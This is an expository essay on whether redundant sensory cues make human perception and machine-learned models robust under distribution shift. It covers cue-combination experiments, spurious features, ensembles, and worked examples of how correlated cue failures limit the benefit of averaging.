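# Whether redundant cues make learned models robust under distribution shift

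## The claim and the terms it uses

A sensory cue is a signal that a perceiver can use to work out some property of the world. Most properties that matter to people come with several cues at once. A person can judge the distance of an approaching car from its apparent size, the small difference between the two eyes' views and the loudness of its engine, and can usually manage without one of these. Psychologists often say this overlap is why human perception stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Machine-learned models also receive inputs with many overlapping signals, yet their accuracy can fall sharply under distribution shift, which occurs when the data they are used on differ from the data they were trained on.

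A person standing near a cow on a beach can recognise it from its outline, its walk, its lowing and the texture of its hide, none of which depends on the sand. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, and also returned "pasture" and "grass". For two pictures of cows at the seaside, "cow" was not among the five most confident labels, though one picture was labelled "mammal". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual diagnosis that the network had learned grass as a predictor of cow. They also mention the converse error, in which a network may label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

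The main experiment by Beery and colleagues is better evidence than a handful of pictures. They trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new photographs from those ten sites and 41% of photographs from new sites, although the species were the same. When they cropped the photographs to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The ratio between the two rates did not shrink, so the background was probably only part of the problem.

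Models newer than those of 2018 still have this weakness, but its severity varies. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes against 20 backgrounds and tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. Accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, with almost no change for some classes and a drop of more than 50 points for others. On the ordinary photographs of ImageNet, the standard test set for image classifiers, they traced only about 9% of CLIP's errors to the background. The cow example illustrates a real failure, but it is a poor guide to how common such failures are.

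The claim is that redundancy explains why the person copes, and that models could become robust the same way. In their 2004 review, *Merging the senses into a robust percept*, Ernst and Bülthoff call the combination of several sources "the key to robust perception", arguing that no system, technical or biological, is powerful enough to perceive accurately under all conditions. Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to neural networks in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*. They assume that predictions made from different cues respond differently to a shift, so it should be possible to merge them into a prediction that is robust to it.

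The cow example is not decisive, because it fits equally well with another explanation, that people may cope because they have one very good cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes tests on objects covered in the surface texture of a different object. People recognised 87% of the shapes without shading or shadows, and adding those cues raised this only to 92%. Networks improved from 35% to 45%. People who do that well without the extra cues may need little more than the cow's outline to recognise it.

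### Cues, features and models

Ernst and Bülthoff admit that psychology has no precise definition of a cue. A workable definition for both people and machines is a measurable signal that carries information about the target, the property the observer or model must judge. A *weak cue* predicts the target only slightly better than chance on its own. For example, a brown coat makes "cow" a little more likely, but horses and deer have brown coats too.

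*Redundant cues* carry overlapping information about the same target, so one can replace another. When someone knocks on a table, their vision, hearing and sense of arm position each provide an estimate of where the knock was. Multiple signals are not always redundant. Ernst (2006) gives the example of feeling an object's weight while seeing its colour, where the signals are complementary and neither could replace the other.

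The *reliability* of a cue is the inverse of the variance of its estimate, r = 1/σ². It measures scatter but not bias. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy is highly reliable in this sense, so weighting instruments by reliability gives its readings a large weight.

Machine-learning researchers usually call a cue a feature. An *invariant feature* keeps the same relation to the target across all the environments under consideration, whereas a *spurious feature*'s relation holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) illustrates the difference with a toy problem about cows and camels. The animal signal is the invariant feature and always matches the class. The background signal (grass or sand) is the spurious one. It matches the class in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the environment, but is far more conspicuous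 because its scale is a hundred times larger.

There is some disagreement over what "spurious" should mean. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) acknowledges that a proper definition is difficult and calls a correlated feature spurious once a classifier picks it up, as when a classifier labels a bird feeder with no bird at it "hummingbird". In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) instead define the term by the data. They split the inputs into core features X_C and spurious features X_S such that Y ⊥ X_S | X_C, which means that once the core features are known, the spurious ones give no further information about the target Y. The second definition is more useful for judging redundancy because it separates what the data contain from what a model does with them.

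*Fusion* is the combination of several inputs or sensors into one prediction, as when a car uses both camera and radar to estimate the distance to an obstacle. An *ensemble* is a predictor formed by averaging the outputs or weights of several models. Eight networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting settings can form an ensemble, but all eight may have learned to rely on the same cue, such as grass.

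Most of the argument depends on the distinction between redundant inputs and redundant use. Redundant inputs are several signals in the world that each predict the target, and a model makes redundant use of them when its output depends on several of those signals. A model can be trained on redundant inputs and still rely on only one. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) recounts an experiment on handwritten digits in which the position of one added pixel revealed the correct label. The strokes in every image were still enough to identify the digit, but models trained on these images did poorly once the experimenters removed the pixel.

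### Three kinds of change

A cue can stop helping in different ways. Random corruption adds noise to a signal or deletes part of it, as when fog covers the pasture or a sensor produces a grainy image. A changed relation leaves the signal clear but alters what it means for the target, as when the cow appears on a beach instead of a pasture. A deliberate perturbation is a change chosen by someone who wants the model to fail. The standard case is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For redundancy, the effect on the cues is what matters, but papers classify these changes differently. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, counts weather and degraded image quality as distribution shift and treats noise from damaged sensors separately.

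Corruption mostly adds scatter, which tends to cancel when a model averages several cues whose errors differ. The error from a changed relation between a cue and the label does not cancel this way. If sand in the background is the misleading cue, it misleads even in a sharp image, and a second photo or a better camera leads to the same answer. An attacker is worse still, because they can search for the change that does the most damage to whatever cues the model uses.

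The same model can therefore pass one test and fail another. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether a given object was present. For two of the smaller models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting three quarters of the image fragments at random lowered accuracy by only about 3%. The fragments may already have held information from their neighbours, so this test may be less severe than it sounds. When the team instead replaced the object with something unrelated and left the rest of the scene alone, LLaVA still answered that the original object was there in 63% of cases, and Qwen in 27%. Some of the apparent tolerance of missing evidence may be reliance on the surroundings.

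Training against one kind of change does not reliably help with another either. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid a texture over small photographs and varied how often it matched the class of the object. They trained simple classifiers on seven fixed image representations. When the training images were degraded and the texture always matched, the classifiers scored 84% on images where texture and object agreed and 6% where they disagreed. When the texture matched only at chance level in training, they scored 57% on the disagreeing images. Training on degraded images had not stopped the classifiers from relying on the texture. Gains can be narrow even among types of image corruption. Yeo and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one type of noise improved performance on other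 noise but hurt it on fog and low contrast.

The most awkward result for the redundancy claim is Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered by an attacker, can push the model towards spurious features. The attacker can change each image only by a limited amount. If the model uses only the core features, the attacker can concentrate the whole change on those, but if the model also uses the background, the attacker must spread the change more thinly. In the paper's linear analysis, the effect appears when the limit applies to the total size of the change (the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms). When the limit applies to each feature separately (the ℓ∞ norm), the attacker can alter extra features without altering the core ones any less, and the effect appears only if the spurious features are larger in scale than the core ones.

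Their tests on twenty adversarially trained image classifiers largely support this. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur but leaves objects in their usual surroundings, the models did about as well as their ordinary accuracy would predict. They did worse than predicted on ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects taken at home from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. When backgrounds were swapped in another test, a standard ResNet-50 network lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained against strong ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9%. The adversarially trained models relied on additional cues, which made them harder to attack but less accurate on objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

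### The four conditions

Redundancy can protect a model only if several cues predict the target (*availability*), enough of them still predict it after the shift (*separate failure*), and the model depends on many of them (*use*). Cues that have failed may also have to lose influence (*reweighting*). An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact.

A model that simply adds or averages its cues can tolerate a few failed ones without detecting or reweighting them. Suppose a model adds up ten cues, each contributing +1 if it points to "cow" and −1 if it points to something else, and answers "cow" when the total is positive. In the pasture, all ten cues point to "cow" and the total is 10. If a change of scene turns two cues against the right answer, the total falls to 6 and the model still answers "cow". With four failed cues the total is 2, and the answer is still the same.

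If the grass cue instead has a weight of 10 and the other nine stay at 1, the pasture scores 19 and the beach scores −1, because the failed grass cue outweighs the nine that still work. This example meets the conditions of availability and separate failure, but not use.

Suppose the weights are equal again, but six of the ten cues are grass, fence, barn, hay, hills and other cattle. A beach removes all six together, though they look like separate pieces of evidence. If each missing cue then counts against "cow", the total is −2. One change in the world commonly makes several cues misleading at once, and adding more cues of the same sort would make this failure worse.

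Reweighting could correct this last case, because the remaining four cues give the right answer once the six misleading ones are dropped. But it is hard to know which to drop, since the six agree with one another and form the majority. Ernst and Bülthoff note that people may discount or veto a source that differs greatly from the others, which is sensible when that source is the one that failed. Yeo and colleagues instead weight each network's prediction by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. Each network works from a differently processed version of the image, such as its edges or a blurred copy. They state that, for each pixel, at least one version must withstand the distortion, and that the estimated uncertainty must track the actual error. At first, the estimated uncertainty stayed low as the predictions got worse, until the team gave the networks extra training on distorted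 images.

So reweighting relaxes the demand for separate failure. With it, one surviving cue may be enough. Without it, the survivors must outweigh the failures.

Redundant cues can lower error in familiar conditions if they are available and the model uses them, provided they do not all err together. To make the model robust to an unplanned shift, the cues must also fail separately, and reweighting is needed only where the failed cues would otherwise outweigh the rest. Yeo and colleagues compared two ensembles, each averaging eight networks with equal weights. In one, every network was given ordinary photographs; in the other, each was given a differently processed version. On clean images the two ensembles had practically the same error, 21.5% and 21.6%. Under corruption, on a scale where lower is better, the ordinary ensemble scored 70.4 and the varied one 67.9, against 76.2 for a single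 network. Varying the cues thus made almost no difference in familiar conditions but gave a modest gain in unfamiliar ones, without reweighting. The test covered only corruptions, however, so it is little evidence about other shifts, such as a change of setting to a beach.

Robustness to an attacker has the strictest requirements. The cues must still fail separately when the attacker chooses which ones to corrupt and may find one small change that corrupts several. If the model reweights its cues, the attacker can also manipulate the weights by making a reliable cue look uncertain or a corrupted one look reliable.

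## When combining cues reduces error

Averaging several cues reduces error when their errors partly cancel. Suppose an observer estimates the distance to a car from several cues, and cue i gives the estimate x_i with variance σ_i². Suppose also that each cue is unbiased, meaning right on average, and that the cues' errors are independent. If the observer takes a weighted average, Σ w_i x_i, with weights that add up to 1, the average is also unbiased and its variance is Σ w_i²σ_i².

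The best weights make this variance as small as possible. Moving a tiny amount of weight ε from cue j to cue i changes the variance by about 2ε(w_iσ_i² − w_jσ_j²). Unless the bracket is zero, moving a little weight one way or the other would lower the variance. At the minimum, w_iσ_i² must therefore be the same for every cue, which makes each weight proportional to 1/σ_i²:

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_j²), with a combined variance of 1 / Σ(1/σ_j²).

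Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. The reliability of a cue is 1/σ². Landy, Banks and Knill (2011) explain in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* that the reliabilities add up, so the combined estimate is never noisier than the best single cue. People often come close to this rule in laboratory tests.

The gain from a second cue can be small when it is less reliable than the first. If one distance cue has a typical error of 1 metre and another of 2 metres, their variances are 1 and 4, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.8, so the typical error falls only from 1 metre to 0.89. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) gives a similar result for signal detection: a second cue half as sensitive as the first raises an observer's sensitivity by at most 12%, compared with 41% for a second cue of equal quality.

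Combining cues with poor weights can be worse than using the better cue alone. In the same example, equal weights give a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, compared with 1 for the less noisy cue. The observer therefore has to know how noisy each cue is, and this changes with the conditions. Landy and colleagues give the example of judging a surface's slant. The difference between the two eyes' views is a much better cue to slant close up than far away, while the reliability of the surface's texture as a cue does not fall with distance, so weights that suit a nearby surface would be wrong for a distant one.

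### Errors that the cues share

The formula for independent cues promises too much if the errors are correlated. Take n equally noisy cues, each with variance σ², and let the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, averaging ten cues gives a variance of 0.37, and averaging a hundred gives about 0.31. Independent cues would give 0.1 and 0.01. Each cue's error can be split into a part that all the cues share, with variance 0.3, and a private part, with variance 0.7. Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the variance never falls below 0.3, however many cues the observer adds.

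We can also express the loss as the number of independent cues that would do as well. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and call the upper limits on precision "remarkably low". In this example, ten cues are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a hundred to 3.3, which is almost the maximum.

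Correlation also changes the best weights. If the errors of the two distance cues, with variances 1 and 4, had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the noisier cue would be zero. The noisier cue would still carry information about the distance, but the better cue would already provide all of it.

Designers of machine-learning ensembles try to lower ρ for this reason. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which predicts by applying a sequence of tests to the input. Each tree is trained on a different random resample of the training data, and each test is chosen using only a random subset of the input variables. According to *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the correlation between trees is typically 0.05 or lower. On a spam detection test, a random forest misclassified 4.88% of e-mails, while an ensemble whose trees differed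 only in their resampled data misclassified 5.4%. Some correlation remains. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, attributes this floor to two causes: different trees reuse the same training examples, and trees grown independently still divide up the data in similar ways.

The textbook defines ρ as the correlation between trees' predictions over repeated draws of training sets from the same population. A value of 0.05 means that the predictions are only weakly correlated across those draws, not that the trees would fail separately if the population changed. The chapter also notes that averaging doesn't change the trees' bias. If every tree is off by 5 in the same direction, the forest is also off by 5.

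### Precision is not robustness

The two distance cues show how much a bias can increase error. Suppose conditions change and the better cue now reads 5 metres too far, with the same scatter as before. The weights were learned before the change, so they stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The table gives the average squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

| Estimate | Squared error before | Bias after | Squared error after |
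|---|---|---|---|
| Better cue alone | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.8 | 4 | 16.8 |
| Equal weights | 1.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Worse cue alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Using the worse cue alone was the least accurate option before the change and is the most accurate after it. Inverse-variance weighting still beats using the better cue alone, but redundancy helps only a little because most of the weight is on the cue that failed. The variance of the weighted estimate is 0.8 both before and after the change, so repeated estimates agree as closely as before even though they are now off by 4 metres.

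Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, notes that combining biased cues can make an estimate more precise but less accurate. Even a modest bias can do this. If two cues are equally noisy and one is biased, their average is less accurate than the unbiased cue alone once the bias exceeds about 1.4 times the standard deviation of either cue.

In the example, equal weights give a lower average error than the weights favoured by the training data if the bias appears in more than about 5% of cases, and a higher one if it is rarer. An observer who has seen only the old conditions cannot estimate how often the bias will appear, so they cannot tell whether equal weights are a sensible precaution. The training data don't help, because they favour the weights that do worse after the change.

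The observer also cannot simply look for the faulty cue. *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults* (Negen, Slater and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who hears a sound straight ahead as coming from 2° to the right and sees its source 1° to the left. With only those two cues, the person cannot tell which one is off. The cues would disagree somewhat even without bias, because both are noisy. *A review of human sensory dynamics* notes that an observer cannot separate random differences from bias without prior knowledge of the biases.

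### Averages that tolerate failed cues

With more than two cues, the sound ones can outnumber a faulty one, and some averaging methods take advantage of this. Statisticians compare averaging methods by their *breakdown point*, the smallest share of inputs that, if corrupted, could move the result arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad input can do this to an ordinary mean, or to any weighted mean that gives it nonzero weight, including an inverse-variance weighted mean.

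The median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, is much harder to move than the mean. With eleven cues it tolerates five failures, because the middle value still lies within the range of the six sound estimates. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest, falls between the two. If it drops two from each end, it tolerates two failures.

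Suppose the car is 20 metres away, every working cue gives exactly 20, and every failed cue gives 50. The errors in metres are as follows.

| Failed cues out of 11 | Mean | Trimmed mean (two dropped at each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 30 |

The median has no error with up to five failed cues, but with six it matches the failed cues and is the least accurate of the three methods. This error at six occurs because the failed cues agree with one another. If three of them read far too high and three far too low, the median would still be 20. The breakdown point describes the worst arrangement of failures, so cues that fail for unrelated reasons will often do less harm than it suggests.

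This protection makes the estimate less precise in familiar conditions. When errors are normally distributed and there are many independent cues, the variance of the median is about 57% larger than that of the mean. The median also doesn't correct an error that all the cues share, since moving every estimate by 3 metres moves the median by 3 metres too.

Perception often involves too few cues for these methods to work. The median of two estimates is the same as their mean. Landy and colleagues consider a surface whose texture indicates a 60° slant, while the difference between the two eyes' views indicates that it is upright. If the cues are equally reliable, a weighted average gives 30°, which fits neither cue. Trimming the outlier doesn't help when it is unclear which cue is the outlier.

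They solve this by building knowledge of how a cue can fail into their model. A circle seen at an angle projects an ellipse into the eye, so a narrow ellipse is a cue to slant, but only if the object is a circle. The model assumes that most ellipses come from circles but some don't. When the ellipse and the two eyes' views suggest similar slants, the model averages them. When the slants are far apart, the object probably isn't a circle, and the model's estimate ends up close to the one from the two eyes. The model can therefore discard a cue even when there are only two, because it specifies how one of them might be wrong. Landy and colleagues think large disagreements come more often from a mistaken assumption like this than from an unusually noisy reading.

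### When cues fail together

For yes-or-no questions, taking the median is the same as taking a majority vote. The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on juries. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that if every voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as more voters join. The same applies to cues, so if eleven cues have independent errors and are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time.

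Now suppose a shift can reverse a cue, so that it gives the opposite answer. In one version, the shift reverses each cue independently with probability 0.2. In another, it reverses all the cues together with probability 0.2 and otherwise reverses none. A single cue is right 62% of the time in both versions (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62), but the majority behaves very differently in each.

| Number of cues | Before the shift | Reversed separately | Reversed together |
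|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 99% | 80% |

Adding cues can recover almost all the lost accuracy if the cues fail separately, but if they all reverse together, accuracy cannot exceed 80%, the probability that the reversal did not happen. This limit does not require a strong correlation, since the correlation between any two cues being right is only about 0.11 when all the cues reverse together.

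The 75% average also combines two very different situations. Eleven cues are right 92% of the time without the reversal and 8% of the time with it. A single reversed cue would still be right 30% of the time, while 101 reversed cues would almost never be right. When cues fail together like this, as when the beach removed six farm cues at once, extra cues make the model worse.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove the general version of this result. In their model, jurors all see the same evidence rather than the crime itself, and that evidence may be misleading, as when the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene. Let M be the probability that a majority interprets the evidence correctly, and q the probability that the evidence points to the truth. The majority reaches the right verdict with probability qM + (1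 − q)(1 − M), where the second term covers juries that misread misleading evidence and are right by accident. As jurors are added, M approaches 1 and the probability of a right verdict approaches q. With M = 0.92 and q = 0.8, the formula gives the 75% in the table.

Dependence among voters does not always have this effect. Dietrich and List point out that in earlier models where some jurors follow an opinion leader, a large jury still approached certainty as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. The ceiling appears when the truth affects all the votes only through the same intermediate factor. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) start from different assumptions and reach a similar but somewhat more hopeful conclusion, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The last column of the table is consistent with this, rising from 62% to 80%, but only as an average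 over the cases with and without a reversal.

Cues can be dependent even when none of them influences the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about voters, since people who vote in secret may still have read the same reports and learned the same concepts. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, before the financial crisis. They shared theoretical assumptions and saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets, so polling a hundred of them would have added little to polling ten.

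The spam test from the textbook chapter includes two cues that would probably fail together. The frequencies of "hp" and "george" were among the random forest's ten most important inputs. The legitimate e-mails came from people at Hewlett-Packard, including one called George, so both words were good signs that a message was genuine. Both would stop being useful at once in a stranger's inbox. The low correlation between the trees would give little protection, because many of them used the same words.

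Robustness therefore depends on how errors correlate after the shift, and training data may contain no information about this. In both versions of the voting example, every cue is right 70% of the time before the shift and the errors are independent, so no amount of training data would distinguish the two versions. Testing the cues one at a time after the shift would not distinguish them either, since each cue would average 62% in both. The cues would have to be tested together and under several different shifts, because a single shift might leave every cue intact.

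The alternative is to know why each cue works. Landy and colleagues list the assumptions behind some common depth cues. Texture is informative if it is spread evenly over a surface, perspective if the lines in the scene are really parallel, and relative motion if the objects are rigid. A patchy lawn breaks the first assumption without affecting the others, so we have reason to expect these cues to fail separately. The case for training models to rely on different cues rests on the same reasoning, although an attacker can look for a change that defeats several at once. We usually have no such list for the features that a neural network learns by itself.

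## How people weigh cues that agree or conflict

An observer combining cues that are noisy but right on average should weight each cue by the inverse of its variance. Testing whether people do this requires measuring how noisy each cue is alone and how much weight people give each one when both are present. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks measured both for vision and touch.

Ernst and Banks asked four people to judge the height of a bar about 55 mm tall. They saw the bar as a pattern of dots through stereo glasses and felt it by gripping it between finger and thumb, while motorised devices pushed back as a real bar would. To make vision noisier, Ernst and Banks shifted the dots at random towards or away from the viewer. The threshold, roughly the height difference that people judged correctly 84% of the time, was about 4.7 mm for touch alone. For vision alone, it was 2.2 mm without added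 noise and 11 mm at the highest of four noise levels.

Because a threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying estimate, vision should get a weight of T_H²/(T_V² + T_H²), where T_V and T_H are the thresholds for vision and touch. That comes to 0.82 without added noise and 0.15 at the highest noise level. To measure the actual weights, Ernst and Banks made some bars look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than they felt. If a bar looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm, an observer who gives vision a weight of 0.82 should match it to an ordinary bar of 56.9 mm. With a weight of 0.15, the match should be 52.9 mm. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones.

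The rule also predicts a lower threshold with both senses than with either one alone. When one sense is much better than the other, the predicted drop is small, from 2.2 to 2.0 mm without added noise and from 4.7 to 4.3 mm at the highest noise level. The measured thresholds were again similar to the predictions.

The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial and nobody received feedback, so people must have set their weights during the one second they saw and felt each bar. Ernst and Banks suggest that people may not need to calculate the noise explicitly to do this. If many neurons each respond most strongly to a particular height, a clear view of the bar produces a sharper peak of activity across them than a noisy view does. If the nervous system then multiplies the activity from vision by the activity from touch, the peak of the product lies closer to the sharper of the two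 peaks.

Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, ran a similar test with sight and hearing. People saw a brief blob of light, heard a click, or got both together, and judged which of two such events was further to the left. Blurring the blob raised the typical visual error from about 1° to about 20°, and the typical error for the click was about 6°. The rule therefore gives vision a weight of 0.97 for the sharpest blob and 0.08 for the most blurred.

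When the light and the click came from slightly different places, people located the event near the light if the light was a sharp blob, near the click if the blob was very blurred, and in between at intermediate blur. The predictions came entirely from the single-cue tests. For six observers whose two senses were about equally precise, thresholds with both cues were lower than the single-cue average by a factor of 1.425, compared with a predicted factor of √2, or 1.414.

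Hearing outweighed vision only under extreme conditions. The blobs had to be about 60° wide, and listeners could locate the click only by the difference in its arrival time at their two ears, which made hearing about six times less accurate than usual. Alais and Burr estimate that with natural sounds, a blur of about 10° would be enough for hearing to outweigh vision, which is still a gross distortion of a visual scene.

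### Why the conflicts are small

When two cues agree, every set of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same average, so the experimenter has to introduce a conflict to measure the weights. The conflict has to be small, because an observer who notices that a bar looks one height and feels another may stop treating the two signals as information about the same bar. None of Ernst and Banks's four observers noticed the conflicts, which were never more than about 11% of the bar's height.

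These experiments provide good evidence about precision but little about robustness, because neither cue fails. Added noise makes vision less precise but leaves it right on average, and the conflict serves only to measure how much weight each cue gets. If we did treat the conflict as a fault in vision, the observer would not look robust. With a weight of 0.82 on vision, a visual error of 6 mm shifts the judgement by 4.9 mm, and the observer doesn't notice anything wrong.

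Landy and colleagues also point out that the usual design can miss unintended cues. For example, the sharpness of the image on a computer screen is a cue that the screen is flat. If this cue makes every simulated surface look too flat, it affects both the surface with conflicting cues and the comparison surface, so the match between them does not change.

### When the cues disagree strongly

Girshick and Banks tested much larger conflicts in 2009. They showed people surfaces on which the slant indicated by texture differed by as much as 75° from the slant indicated by the two eyes' views. People matched each surface to one with only one cue. When the conflict was small, the perceived slant lay between the two cues, as weighted averaging predicts. When it was large, the perceived slant agreed with one cue, and the other had almost no influence. People followed the texture in some conditions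 and the two eyes' views in others, and the cue they disregarded was not always the noisier one.

A weighted average with fixed weights can't produce this behaviour because of the shape of the likelihood. The likelihood of a slant is the probability of getting the observed cue if the surface had that slant. For a cue with Gaussian noise, it is a bell curve. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, which peaks at the inverse-variance weighted average of the two cues however far apart they are. The tails of a Gaussian fall so steeply that a slant far from either cue has a likelihood near zero, so a compromise is the least improbable answer.

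A likelihood with heavier tails is nearly flat far from its peak, so it hardly favours one slant over another there, and the other cue determines the estimate. Heavy tails arise when a cue depends on an assumption that is usually but not always true. The narrow ellipse from the previous section, for example, indicates slant only if the object is a circle. *Robust cue integration* (Knill, 2007) illustrates this with a world where 90% of ellipses come from circles and 10% from randomly shaped ellipses. The likelihood is then a mixture of a narrow curve and a broad one.

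A simplified version with invented noise levels shows how the weight changes. Suppose the two eyes' views give an object's slant with a standard deviation of 4°. The object's outline gives the slant equally precisely if the object is a circle, but with a standard deviation of 20° if it isn't. The observer does not know whether the object is a circle, and judges from how much the two slant estimates differ.

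| Conflict between the cues | Probability that the object is a circle | Weight of the outline | Shift in perceived slant towards the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 96% | 0.48 | 2.4° |
| 15° | 56% | 0.30 | 4.4° |
| 25° | 0.4% | 0.04 | 1.0° |

The observer rejects the outline at large conflicts because its likelihood has heavy tails. If its standard deviation for circles were 2° instead of 4°, the outline would get about four fifths of the weight when the cues nearly agree, but the observer would still reject it at a conflict of 25°. An observer can therefore reasonably reject the more precise cue. Girshick and Banks could predict their results with a model in which both likelihoods had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so that either cue could be rejected.

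*Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex* (2018) describes their data differently, as a return to the more reliable cue when the conflict grows. That may describe many of the conditions, but it leaves out those in which people rejected the less noisy cue.

Knill's two experiments used outlines and the two eyes' views as cues. The weight people gave the outline fell smoothly as the conflict grew, but did not reach zero. The mixture model fitted these results well, with noise levels similar to those earlier studies had measured for shape judgments. The table also shows a weight above zero, 0.04 at 25°, because the flat part of a heavy tail still slopes a little.

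### Inferring whether two signals share a source

A light and a sound can disagree for a different reason. Both may be accurate, but about different things. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) model an observer who first judges whether the two signals have one source or two. Write x_V for the position at which the observer sees the light, x_A for the position at which they hear the sound, and C for the number of sources. Before taking the positions into account, the observer gives a single source the probability p_common. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a single source is then

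p(C=1 | x_V, x_A) = p(x_V, x_A | C=1) p_common / [p(x_V, x_A | C=1) p_common + p(x_V, x_A | C=2)(1 − p_common)].

The observer also works out where the sound would be in each case. With one source, the estimate ŝ₁ is an inverse-variance weighted average of the light, the sound and a general expectation that things are straight ahead. With two sources, the estimate ŝ₂ leaves out the light. The final estimate is a compromise between them:

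ŝ_A = p(C=1 | x_V, x_A) ŝ₁ + p(C=2 | x_V, x_A) ŝ₂.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people, who saw a flash and heard a burst of noise at the same moment and reported where each had been. The flash and the noise each came from one of five positions spread over 20°. The fitted standard deviations were 2.14° for vision, 9.2° for hearing and 12.3° for expected positions, and the fitted p_common was 0.28.

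Suppose the observer hears the sound straight ahead, at 0°, and sees the light at 10°. If there is one source, only noise separates the two readings, so they should typically be within about 9° of each other. With two sources, a typical gap would be about 20°. A 10° gap is almost equally likely either way, with a likelihood ratio of 0.96, so the odds of a single source fall only from 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, to 0.37, a probability of 27%. An observer certain of a single source would place the sound at 9.2°, because vision is much more precise than hearing, while one certain of two sources would place it at 0°. Weighting these two estimates by their probabilities gives a final estimate of 0.27 × 9.2, or 2.5°.

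| Light seen at | Probability of one source | Estimate if certain of one source | Final estimate of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 4.6° | 1.6° |
| 10° | 27% | 9.2° | 2.5° |
| 20° | 7% | 18.4° | 1.3° |
| 30° | 0.5% | 27.7° | 0.1° |

If people averaged the two cues without considering whether they came from the same source, they would hear the sound almost at the light's location, however far apart the two were. In this model, the light shifts the sound's perceived location more as the distance between them grows, but at larger distances the shift shrinks. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, reports the same gradual change in experiments on sight and hearing, with partial combination at intermediate distances.

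The causal inference model explained 97% of the variance in people's responses. A model that always combined the cues explained 56% of the variance in how far the flash shifted the perceived position of the noise. A model that never combined them fitted the full set of responses much better than the one that always did, but clearly worse than causal inference. People in this experiment mostly kept the flash and the noise separate, which is consistent with the low value of p_common.

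The test by Körding and colleagues is less strict than those of Ernst and Banks and of Alais and Burr, who predicted performance with two cues from performance with one. Körding and colleagues fitted their model's four parameters to the two-cue responses themselves. To check for overfitting, they fitted the model to half of each person's responses and predicted the other half, and it still explained 96% of the variance.

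A stranger result from an earlier experiment also supports the model. People pointed to a sound and said whether it had come from the same place as a light. When they said "different places", they pointed slightly too far from the light, as though it had repelled the sound. The model reproduces this without any repulsion. Suppose the sound is at 0° and the light is 5° to the right. Because hearing is noisy, the observer sometimes hears the sound too far right and sometimes too far left. When they hear it too far right, it seems close to the light and they report one source. They therefore report two sources mainly when they hear it too far left, away from the light.

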